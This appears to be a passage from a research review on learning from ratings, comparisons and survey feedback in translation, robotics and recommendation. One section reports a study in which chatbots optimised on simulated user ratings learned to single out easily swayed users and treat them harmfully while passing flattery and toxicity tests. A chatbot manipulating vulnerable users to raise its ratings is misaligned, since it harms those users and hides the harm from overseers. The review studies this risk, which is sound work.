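In their translation experiments, Nguyen and colleagues knew the true score behind each distorted rating, sentence-level BLEU, so they could measure how much it rose during training. This tests whether flawed ratings still lead to better translations, but not whether the model spreads its probability correctly over several good ones.

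The researchers first trained German–English and Chinese–English systems on transcripts of TED talks. Each system then made one pass over about 165,000 sentences, receiving only scores as feedback. It had already seen nearly all of these sentences with their correct translations. With undistorted scores, average quality rose by 2.82 points from 38.26 for German and by 1.08 points from 32.79 for Chinese.

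Even an exact score could be misleading. In one test, the German system started with very little training. Learning from scores raised the measure used for scoring by 7.07 points, while learning from correct translations of the same sentences raised it by 2.94. On unseen text, measured with a version of BLEU that covers the whole text at once and agrees better with human judgement, correct translations gave the larger gain, 3.94 compared with 1.61 from scores. For the fully trained German system, however, scores gave the larger gain on both measures.

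To imitate star ratings, Nguyen and colleagues rounded the score to a few evenly spaced values. Rounding to six or more values did no measurable harm, but with fewer, the gains shrank steadily. A five-star scale is therefore just below the threshold. With only two values, like a thumbs up or down, the systems still improved by at least a point.

In contrast, the more recent *CoRPO* (2025) found that using a 4-point scale instead of a 10-point one as a training reward raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. The suggested reason is that small amounts of partial credit give the model very little to learn from. Both results can be right. Nguyen and colleagues started from a score that was exact by definition, so rounding could only remove information, whereas some of the fine distinctions a judge has to come up with may not be worth keeping.

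Noise did more damage than coarseness or skew. To simulate realistic noise, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translated sentences, each rated by several people on a scale of 0 to 100. People agreed fairly well about very bad and very good translations, but a translation that averaged 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. The systems lost nothing when the noise had about a fifth of the variance found in the human data. When it had the full variance, they lost about 30% of their improvement, presumably because one rating per sentence was too few to average out the errors.

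The simulated errors depended only on how good a translation was. Nguyen and colleagues point out that real errors probably also depend on the sentence itself. This matters because repeated ratings don't remove an error that many people share, such as mistaking a fluent mistranslation for a good one.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that errors tied to particular questions do more harm than earlier work had suggested. They studied mathematics problems in which the model gets a reward of 1 for matching a stored answer and 0 otherwise. Some earlier studies had reported that training on entirely wrong answers worked almost as well as training on right ones. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. When they removed those, training on the rest gave accuracy 8 to 10%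 lower than training on correct answers, about the same as rewarding the model only for using the right answer format.

They suggest that the model could earn rewards by repeating errors it was already inclined to make, because the wrong answers were mistakes the same base model had made earlier. Methods that correct for random errors did not help. The same held for human mistakes that no experimenter had introduced. Zhu and Kang had to correct 62% of a set of 600 database queries, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5 to 12% less accurate.

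To simulate skewed ratings, Nguyen and colleagues raised each score s to a power ρ. A power above 1 imitates harsh raters, and a power below 1 imitates generous ones. The systems kept at least 90% of their improvement for most values of ρ. Only extreme harshness did much harm. At ρ = 4, which turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008, the Chinese system lost 35% of its improvement.

That robustness probably does not carry over to target distributions. Raising scores to a power keeps their order but changes their spacing. In the recipe example, ρ = 4 would turn ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0 into 1, 0.06 and 0. With the original β of 0.546, the best model would suggest vegetables 60% of the time, fish 16% and meat 24%, whereas the target is 50%, 30% and 20%. Fish loses almost half its share because the power lowers only the middle rating.

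A reward model can learn some of the spacing between grades from the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for comparisons with grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Its method estimates the difference in reward each grade represents, whereas in earlier methods developers picked the numbers by hand. This could account for a distortion common to all raters. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the same skew to every score in a run, so neither study deals with harsh and generous people rating different answers.

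### Simulated users who can be swayed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies chatbots that have information about the user and can adapt to it, whereas in the translation experiments the score did not depend on who was reading. The study simulated conversations in four settings, including emotional support and travel bookings. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the user model assigned to each.

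They labeled the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth thumbs down, and ignored the rest. The result resembles a real log in which only delighted or annoyed users react. They trained the chatbot on these two groups rather than on the scores themselves, then collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

In the emotional-support setting, the researchers varied the share of users whom the chatbot could sway into giving high ratings to harmful replies. A background note gave the chatbot some information about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users could be swayed, the trained chatbot learned to recognise them and behave harmfully toward them, while still treating everyone else appropriately. Its ratings rose throughout, so a higher score did not mean a better answer for the most vulnerable users.

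Selecting extreme ratings may give a small group more influence. If the positive examples are the top-rated sixteenth of all conversations pooled together, the 2% of users who always give top marks can supply up to 32% of them. This would be hard to see in the overall average, which would rise by only 0.08 if that 2% raised their ratings from 5 to 9 and no other ratings changed.

Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained on feedback from users of whom 2% were swayable scored the same as the original. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, reduced the harm only a little. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in others it led to harmful behaviour that was harder to detect.

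Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is artificial. Its booking system always fails, for example. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They considered repeating the experiment on people costly and ethically doubtful, because it would mean releasing one possibly harmful version after another. Evidence about flattery and real users comes from deployed chatbots.

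### What simulated users cannot show

A simulation shows what training does if users rate in a certain way, but not whether real users rate that way or how many do. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% themselves, so their result isn't an estimate of the share of real users whom a chatbot could sway.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then gave the same tasks and agent to 31 simulated users. The simulated users were politer, volunteered more information and complained less. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. More capable language models were not reliably better at imitating people.

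Their ratings were off too, by an amount that depended on the question. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the overall score by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount for leniency would make its ratings of task completion worse. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar pattern in success rates. Simulated users underestimated how often agents succeed on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

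Individual tastes seem even harder to predict. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of a personalised research report its user would dislike. Given examples and information about the user's own work, the models did no better than always guessing the more common reaction.

Training models to act as users may make their ratings agree better with people's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated ratings with those that people gave in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. At every model size tested, ratings from trained models correlated more strongly with people's ratings than those from models that were only prompted to act as users. However, correlation would not show whether the simulated ratings were generally too high.

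A simulated user can make errors in the conversation as well as in the rating. The design of *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, can separate the two. In one condition, a simulated user ranks four models after reading a real person's conversations with them. In the other, it ranks the models after talking to all four itself.

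## Studies of how people use rating scales

An experimenter chooses how a simulated rater makes mistakes, but a developer working with real people has to find out whether two raters would give an answer the same score, whether one rater would give it the same score twice, and whether a gap of two stars means twice as much as a gap of one. Researchers have studied the first two questions far more than the third.

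### Ratings and comparisons of the same translations

In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that unreliable ratings explained why an earlier attempt to train a translation system on users' stars had failed. They translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two systems, one general and one adapted to the talks. They then picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed greatly on an automatic quality measure. Sixteen students fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("Very Bad") to 5 ("Very Good"). Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or stated no preference. A quarter of the translations came up twice to test whether each person judged them consistently.

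To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

For star ratings, the disagreement between two scores is the square of their difference. Chance disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha is 1 if all raters agree on the score for each translation, and 0 if two scores for the same translation differ, on average, as much as two random scores do.

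| Agreement (alpha) | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | – |
| Between one rater's first and second judgements, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

An alpha of 0.23 is low. It means that the squared difference between two people's scores for the same translation was 77% of what chance would produce. Standardising reduced that to 72%, so differences in severity and range explained only a small part of the disagreement. Standardising is usually less reliable because people have seen answers of different quality, but these raters had scored the same translations. Raters' own inconsistency seems to have mattered more, since two scores from the same person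 still differed by about 60% of the chance level.

Raters disagreed partly about what makes a good translation. One German passage told readers to find out how they would survive, then added that most players had kept the habits they learned in the game. The English version was just "Find out how you would survive." It was among the most disputed translations, presumably because some raters judged the English sentence itself and others judged what was missing. Raters also said that weighing different kinds of error was one of the hardest parts of the task. Correcting for differences in raters' severity can't resolve this kind of disagreement.

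The safer conclusion is that ratings were about as reliable as comparisons, which is useful to know because people often assume otherwise. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) reads too much into the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 when it cites them as evidence that comparisons are not easier to judge than single translations. The two kinds of feedback were equally reliable before any data were dropped. Ratings were more reliable only after dropping the inconsistent raters, and dropping the disputed translations instead made comparisons slightly more reliable. The students themselves found comparing a little easier, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

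### From noisy ratings to better translations

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of feedback. For the ratings, they standardised each person's scores, averaged them for each translation and fitted a model to the averages. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. They also trained both models on a much larger set of automatically scored translations, which kept the models from memorising the few that people had judged.

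The test compared a reward model's ranking of 1,314 new translations with their ranking by translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to make a translation match a human one. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relation.

| Feedback | Raters | Alpha for single raters | Estimated reliability of the average | Rank correlation of the reward model |
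|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, standardised | 16 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Ratings, most consistent raters | 8 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Pairs | 14 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Pairs, most consistent raters | 5 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The fourth column is this report's own calculation using the Spearman–Brown formula, kα / (1 + (k − 1)α), which estimates how reliable the average of k raters is if their errors are independent. This may explain why dropping half of the raters nearly doubled alpha but barely improved the reward model. The average of sixteen raters who agree poorly is already fairly reliable, and the average of eight who agree better is only slightly more so. A deployed chatbot usually gets one rating per answer, so the reliability of its ratings is closer to 0.28 than to 0.86.

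Ratings clearly produced a better reward model than pairwise comparisons, but reliability doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers replaced human judgments with an exact automatic score, the correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, so the gap was at least as large without human error. The 800 translations also gave the rating model 800 scores to learn from, but gave the pairwise model only 400 comparisons.

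The researchers then used the reward models to adapt the general translation system to the talks. They measured the results with BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases, usually up to four words long, also appear in a human translation. Scores run from 0 to 100, with a penalty for output that is too short. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on pairs. Training directly on the 800 averaged ratings gave 27.5. Further training on human translations of talks would have raised the score by up to 7 points, so the reward model trained on ratings achieved about a sixth of the available improvement.

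This is a real gain in a new domain from very little feedback. But BLEU scored only one translation of each sentence, found by searching for a likely one, so the result does not show whether the system moved closer to a target distribution over several good translations.

### What comparisons leave out

Consistent ratings may still carry no information about how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this information is necessary, and they prove, using only two prompts, that comparisons cannot always identify the best model.

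Suppose one prompt asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat and the other asks for a birthday message. Two developers agree that model 1 gives the better answer about the mushroom and model 2 writes the better message. One developer runs a foraging guide and would choose model 1, while the other sells greeting cards and would choose model 2. Because they would judge every comparison the same way, a training method that uses only comparisons must pick the same model for both developers. That model will be wrong for one of them, and collecting more comparisons cannot fix this.

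A similar problem arises within one prompt if a model is treated as a distribution over answers. Suppose a recipe service can either always suggest fish, or suggest vegetables half the time and meat the other half. If vegetables are rated 1, fish 0.9 and meat 0, always suggesting fish has the higher average rating, 0.9 against 0.5. If fish is rated 0.1 instead, the mix has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1, even though the order of the three dishes hasn't changed.

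The proof assumes that a comparison reveals only which answer is better. In practice people sometimes choose differently, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over one with such a mistake, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the frequencies would be about the same although the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two answers, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

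### Asking for money instead of stars

To measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, Whitfill and Slocum showed five labelers more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, the labelers chose the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. They reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The amounts seem sensible in the published examples. A full answer to a question about data structures got a standardised value of 6.34 when the other reply contained only a spreadsheet error. An explanation of the term "nuclear family" that was slightly more informative than the other got 0.13.

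The researchers trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then used both to predict amounts for pairs that neither had seen. The model trained on amounts had 56% lower squared error, which the researchers take as evidence that amounts contain information that choices lack. But the test favours that model, because it was trained to minimise squared error in amounts, while the other was trained to predict the winner. Some of the improvement may come from predicting amounts of a suitable overall size rather than from predicting which amounts are large.

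A smaller, more convincing experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could judge each model as a whole. In 401 such cases, training on amounts favoured the model the labeler preferred 90% of the time, and training on choices did so 83% of the time. Where the two methods disagreed, the amounts were right in 92% of cases and the choices in 33%. So the amounts added up across prompts roughly as distances should. The experiment also helps show how much the theorem matters in practice, because choices alone were enough in five cases out of six.

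The argument for money depends on an extra dollar being worth the same to a labeler however much the labeler has already spent. That is plausible for small sums, but comparing people is harder because five dollars means more to some than to others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which brings back the assumption that everyone cares equally strongly on average. The labelers also didn't actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite a finding from economics that stated and real payments are not very different, but that research mostly concerns goods that people are used to buying. In some of the data, labelers did not use money and instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

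None of this tests star ratings, and the theorem doesn't apply to them, because stars can express more than order. Training depends on whether equal gaps in stars stand for equal gaps in value, and Whitfill and Slocum give no evidence either way. They object that five stars are not five times as good as one, but training doesn't require that, and their own appendix implies that ratios between scores are irrelevant.

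A better objection is that a five-star scale has too few levels. In the medical example, correcting the dangerous error is worth 500 times as much as improving the wording of another answer, but the largest gap on the scale is four times the smallest. If a rater gives the correction four extra stars and each wording improvement one, the correction outweighs two wording improvements but not five. Averaging many people's ratings can produce gaps smaller than one star, though only if some raters give both versions the same rating.

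Even perfectly accurate rating differences would measure how much better one answer is than another, but the log-ratio condition requires them to measure how much more often the model should give the better answer.

### Using only the order of the classes

A developer who doesn't know whether the steps on a rating scale are equal can avoid assuming that they are. Rating-based reinforcement learning, White and colleagues' method that sorts clips of simulated robots into classes, partly avoids this assumption by estimating the boundaries between classes from the data.

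In one study, 20 people each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing clips in pairs. The robots learned at least as well from ratings as from comparisons, and people found rating less demanding. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons. But each comparison covers two clips, so people got through more clips per minute when comparing, about 17. In a separate test, three to seven rating classes worked better than two or eight. That fits the intuition that two classes discard too much information and eight are hard to tell apart, but the test had only one expert rater, who was one of the researchers, and three runs for each number of classes.

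White and colleagues' method pulls the predicted score of every clip in a class toward the middle of that class. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a method without this pull, called R4. It draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and compares each clip's rank with its class. Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is their mean, 0.67. Training adjusts the rewards until the ranks match the classes. Clips within a class may have any rewards between those of the classes below and above.

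Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, a reward function minimises this loss exactly when it ranks every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. No method could narrow the choice of reward function further without additional assumptions. With noisy ratings, the order is still correct if better clips get higher ratings on average.

For a developer who wants a target distribution, however, the proof shows that order alone is not enough to choose the rewards. In the recipe example, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 have zero loss, and so do rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, but only the first set can lead to the target.

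Rating classes settle more than comparisons within a prompt, because all the answers share one scale. If model 1 raises one answer from one star to five, and model 2 raises another from three stars to four, the first gain is larger because its range contains the second. Whitfill and Slocum prove that pairwise comparisons cannot settle trade-offs of this kind. Rating classes still cannot show whether a gain from one star to two is larger than a gain from four to five.

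R4 suits how people rated clips in its user study. Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Participants could use as many rating classes as they liked, and could add a lower one if they saw a clip worse than any before it. They used 4 to 12 classes each, and some put only one clip in certain classes. They often gave different ratings to clips with about the same built-in environment reward.

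Despite this variety, robots trained with R4 did much better than robots trained on the same ratings with White and colleagues' method. The hopping robot's final average score was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the other method. R4 also did almost as well with human ratings as with error-free simulated ones. These results show that people's ratings rank behaviour in a useful order. They don't show that the steps between classes are meaningless, since neither method assumes that the numerical gaps between classes measure differences in quality. Kharyal and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each participant, so the results don't depend on one person's 7 meaning the same as another's.

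### Ratings at the ends of the scale

People given a five-point scale may mostly use its endpoints. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to question research papers as a good peer reviewer would. They began by scoring questions from 1 to 5 on effort (whether the question demands real thought), evidence (whether it points to something specific in the paper) and grounding (whether it concerns the paper's actual content). A quarter of the way through the annotations, more than 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5. The researchers then switched to a yes-or-no judgement on each criterion.

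The questions may have been that different, since some came from human reviewers and others from language models, which often just rephrased the abstract. Or the criteria may have invited a yes or a no whatever the scale. Sharma and colleagues wrote the criteria and did the rating themselves, so other raters might have used the middle of the scale more. Either way, a developer who trained on such scores would in effect be using a binary rating. The spacing between 2, 3 and 4 would hardly matter, and the model would get almost no guidance on how often to give each acceptable answer.

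Their final reward recovers some gradation by adding up the three yes-or-no judgements, so a question can score 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each point has a definite meaning, unlike the step from three stars to four. But the sum weights effort, evidence and grounding equally, which is the developer's choice and not something the raters expressed.

### A reward model for each rater

If people want different things, pooling their ratings mixes their targets. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training a separate reward model for each rater. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 computer-generated research ideas, five for each of 400 requests, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Three language models scored the same ideas in more detail. The test measured how often a reward model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as a given rater, excluding pairs that the rater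 had scored equally.

| Ratings to predict | Model trained on the same person | Model trained on the other person | Models trained on language models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54–67% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 46–62% |

Each researcher's own reward model was the most accurate, but the other researcher's was nearly as accurate. The 1.9-point difference could be chance, since the test had only 80 requests. The models trained on language models' scores did far worse, although the comparison isn't exact because they also received a literature review as input. The two researchers seem to have had mostly the same taste, and a language model would have been a poor substitute for either.

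The training treats each one-point step on the rating scale as equal. Part of the loss converts ratings into target probabilities, and each extra point multiplies an idea's odds by e², or about 7.4, whether the step is from −2 to −1 or from 1 to 2. The accuracy test checks only order, so it would not reveal a mistake in the spacing between ratings.

Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train an idea generator. The first researcher preferred the generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second did so in 17 of 30. Both results are compatible with no preference. The training objective had no KL penalty, so nothing in it kept the ideas varied. The researchers judged ideas one pair at a time, which would not reveal repetition.

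The full reward in Gu and colleagues' study subtracts penalties for ideas that a separate judge finds unfaithful to the literature, unoriginal, infeasible, unimportant or incoherent. They also trained a version without that judge, relying mainly on a reward model's predictions of how one of the language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, would rate each idea. Terra chose the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons, even though the other version had been trained mainly on predictions of Terra's ratings. The problem lies in the reward model, which would also be needed to predict a person's ratings.

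### Which assumptions survive

The best-supported assumption is that average ratings put answers in roughly the right order. Using ratings, researchers have improved translations, trained robots and predicted which of two research ideas a person would prefer. The assumption holds much better for averages over several raters, or over many ratings from one person, than for a single score.

Different people do not always give the same answer the same rating. Standardising the translation raters' scores reduced their disagreement only slightly. Raters share a target more closely in some tasks than in others. Two researchers were nearly interchangeable as raters, while translation raters disagreed about whether a fluent but incomplete sentence was good.

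The only direct support for equal spacing comes from stated payments, whose sizes predicted which of two models a labeler would prefer overall. These studies provide no comparable evidence for stars. An experimenter could easily test this by asking the same people to give both stars and amounts of money to the same answers, then checking whether a step from one star to two is worth as much to them as a step from four to five. Testing whether ratings follow the log density ratio would also require a target that the experimenter knows and the raters have not been told. The raters in Fan and colleagues' cuisine experiment knew the target proportions and scored to reach them, so their success does not answer that question.

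## Field trials that compare ratings with other signals

The raters in those studies had agreed to judge, and most had a clear task. Customers rate things while doing something else, often without being told what a star means. Field trials therefore also test whether customers' ratings measure what the developer wants to improve.

### Star ratings on eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, reported the first attempt to train a neural translation system on feedback from real users. They started with an English-to-Spanish model trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from sources including parliamentary debates and film subtitles. The training data contained no product titles. The goal was to adapt the model to eBay product titles, most of which are strings of keywords, so the trial directly tests whether ratings can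 move a model toward a domain. The model was a recurrent network, a design now largely abandoned in translation, but the comparisons between training methods are still useful.

Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and were asked to rate the translation out of five stars. The log held about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Two thirds of the titles had only one rating, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the others. Most ratings were high, and 58% of the titles had an average of five stars.

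Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the translations, using written criteria that put accuracy ahead of fluency. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The annotators also hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.12. This somewhat understates their agreement, because kappa treats a four and a five as being as different as a one and a five.

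The missing correlation does not prove that shoppers rated at random, because comparing them with such inconsistent annotators could hide a real relationship. In one example, shoppers gave a translated title for bean seeds one star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.66. The low rating may have been justified, since the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved the "King" of a variety called Purple King to the other end of the title.

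Three other annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shopper ratings. They were more consistent (kappa 0.45), and a majority of them agreed with 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to agree with high ratings and disagree with low ones, which suggests many shoppers gave low ratings for reasons the annotators couldn't see in the translation.

### Training on real and shuffled ratings

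eBay's live system had produced the rated translations, always showing the one it considered best. The new model had to learn from this stored log. The simplest method increased the average, over the log, of

reward × probability of the logged translation,

after dividing each probability by the total for its batch. Without this division, as Kreutzer and colleagues explain in their 2020 review of learning from such logs, training can raise the probability of every translation with a reward above zero, including bad ones. The researchers also subtracted the running average reward, so that a below-average rating counted against a translation. A second method added a reward model trained on the stars.

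To check whether the ratings contained useful information, the researchers shuffled them among the translations and trained again. The table shows BLEU scores and edit rates, both measured against human translations of 1,000 titles. A lower edit rate is better.

| Training | BLEU | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Shuffled star ratings as the reward | 28.19 | 57.64 |
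| Star ratings and a reward model | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Imitating a random selection | 34.16 | 48.12 |
| Imitating five-star translations only | 34.35 | 47.99 |

Training on real ratings gave the same BLEU score as training on shuffled ones, slightly below that of the starting model. The reward model was no better. Its predictions correlated with held-out ratings at only about 0.1, and it greatly overrated translations with major faults. Training with it raised the average predicted rating by 1.49 points, from 53.93, but the edit rate, which measures distance from the human translations, became much worse.

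The researchers got far better results when they ignored the stars and trained the model to imitate every logged translation, with an extra reward for producing similar text. This raised BLEU by six points, about as much as the same method did with human translations of 62,162 titles. Imitating only the five-star translations worked about as well as imitating a random selection of the same size, and neither result differed significantly from using the whole log. This comparison is a fairly weak test of the stars because 55% of the random selection also had five stars, but it gives no sign that the five-star translations were better.

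The model had therefore improved by seeing text from the domain. eBay's live system already translated product titles, so the new model learned their vocabulary and format by imitating it. As the theory of approved answers showed, a model can reach its target by imitating only highly rated output, but only if approval depends on the output in the right way.

The training method could also have been at fault, so the researchers tested it with simulated ratings. A program scored each translation against a human one, with no noise. The simplest method raised BLEU from 28.38 to 30.19, and the one with a reward model reached 31.11. Shuffling the scores lowered the result to 28.20. This shows that the method could learn from a log when the scores were accurate. However, the simulated log held the starting model's own translations instead of the live system's, so the two tests differ in more than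 the ratings.

### What the stars may have measured

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been reacting to the product photo, the product itself or the whole transaction, and that some may have rated maliciously. Many of the original titles were also badly written. Even shoppers trying to judge the translation may have judged different things. Someone who reads little English can tell whether a Spanish title sounds natural, but not whether it is accurate.

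In theory, an opinion about the product need not do any harm, because the log-ratio condition allows ratings to include any amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If shoppers who dislike a kettle take two stars off every translation of its title, a developer can still compare the translations.

eBay's log made that comparison impossible because the live system showed only one translation of each title. Training compared it with translations of other titles instead. Suppose the kettle's title gets two stars and a popular phone charger's gets five, although both translations are equally good. Training then makes the charger's translation more probable and the kettle's less so. More ratings of the same two translations would not help, because this kind of error does not average out.

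The 2020 review by Kreutzer and colleagues describes this lack of variety as a general problem with logs from commercial systems, which avoid showing people second-best output. It cites proofs that learning from such logs can be impossible. In practice, words that recur across titles provide some variety, and the simulation shows that this can be enough when the scores depend only on the translation.

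### Learning from search queries

eBay also had a record of what shoppers searched for. When someone typed a query in Spanish, the site translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it together with the query. The researchers removed cases in which the query had probably been mistranslated or the search had gone wrong, which left 164,065 examples, or 15% of the original collection.

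They then rewarded the model for each word in its translation that matched the query, allowing for small differences in spelling. For example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the translated title used "cerradura", which more often means a door lock. A translation that used "candado" would earn a higher reward.

Query recall, the share of a query's words that appear in the translated title, rose from 46% for the starting model to 68% after training with this reward. Most of that gain again came from training on text from the domain, because imitating the logged titles without the query reward raised recall to 63%. The query reward added the other five points, which put the model above the 65% scored by eBay's live system.

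Overall translation quality changed much less. BLEU was 34.52 with the query reward and 34.39 when the model only imitated the same log, although the edit rate improved by about a point. The main benefit seems to have been better word choice. The starting model had translated a set of makeup brushes as makeup biscuits, while the trained model used "brochas", the word in the shoppers' queries. But the trained model also translated makeup foundation as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

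The researchers had to combine this reward with imitation because the reward alone could easily have made the model collapse into writing only the words in the query.

Search queries and star ratings differ in more than whether the shopper meant to give feedback, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of intent. A query contains some of the words the shopper wants to see, which makes it closer to a partial correct answer than to a score. It can be used to judge any new translation of the title word by word, whereas a star rating scores one translation as a whole. The shopper also typed the query before seeing the product, so a photo or a late delivery could not affect its wording.

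### Satisfaction surveys in recommender systems

Ratings have worked better in systems that recommend videos and other items. These systems usually learn from behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time, but people sometimes spend a long time on things they don't like. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues added survey answers to the reward of a large Google recommender (*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, 2025). They had analysed more than two million survey responses and found that people who finished the same proportion of an item could give it very different ratings.

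The survey asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, an item they had recently watched or read. Only about 2% responded, so the system had one rating for every few thousand interactions. To fill the gaps, the researchers trained a network to predict whether a person would be satisfied with an item, counting 4 and 5 as satisfied. Since most responses were high, they gave the unsatisfied ones extra weight in training and then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions.

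The reward multiplied engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction, but was zero if that probability was below 0.75. Suppose someone watches two videos for ten minutes each, with predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Multiplication alone gives rewards of 9 and 7, and the cut-off reduces the 7 to 0. The first video scores higher either way, but the cut-off pushes the model much more strongly toward recommending videos like it. In live tests, multiplication without the cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

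With the cut-off, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93% over a month, compared with a version that learned from engagement alone. Both changes were statistically significant. They were small, but the new reward trained only one of several components that proposed items, and a separate system still chose what to show. These two measures used predictions from a different satisfaction model than the one used in the reward. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%. These three changes are better evidence because the satisfaction network had not learned from any of those signals.

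Two other companies have reported similar results. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a survey on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The survey appeared on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answered it fewer than 2% of the times it appeared, or less than once per 10,000 views. The table compares the three trials by their effect on later survey answers.

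| | Question | Change in high ratings | Change in low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christakopoulou and colleagues | How satisfying was this item? (1–5) | +0.48% | −1.89% |
| Meta | How well does this video match your interests? (1–5) | +5.4% | −6.84% |
| Li and colleagues, first setting | Are you satisfied with this video? (yes, no, uncertain) | +0.93% | −0.65% |
| Li and colleagues, second setting | The same | +0.53% | −1.13% |

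The percentages are not directly comparable, because the companies changed different parts of their systems and asked different questions. They also show only that training on survey answers improved survey answers. No company had a target distribution to compare its recommendations with. Meta reports more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, the opposite of collapse, but it gives no figures and lists more diverse recommendations as a remaining goal.

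Because people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, Meta gave more weight to under-represented kinds of response. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google had already found in live tests that correcting for different response rates raised satisfaction (*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, 2020). The simplest correction gives an answer from a group with a 0.5% response rate four times the weight of one from a group with a 2% response rate. This works only if the people who respond are typical of their group.

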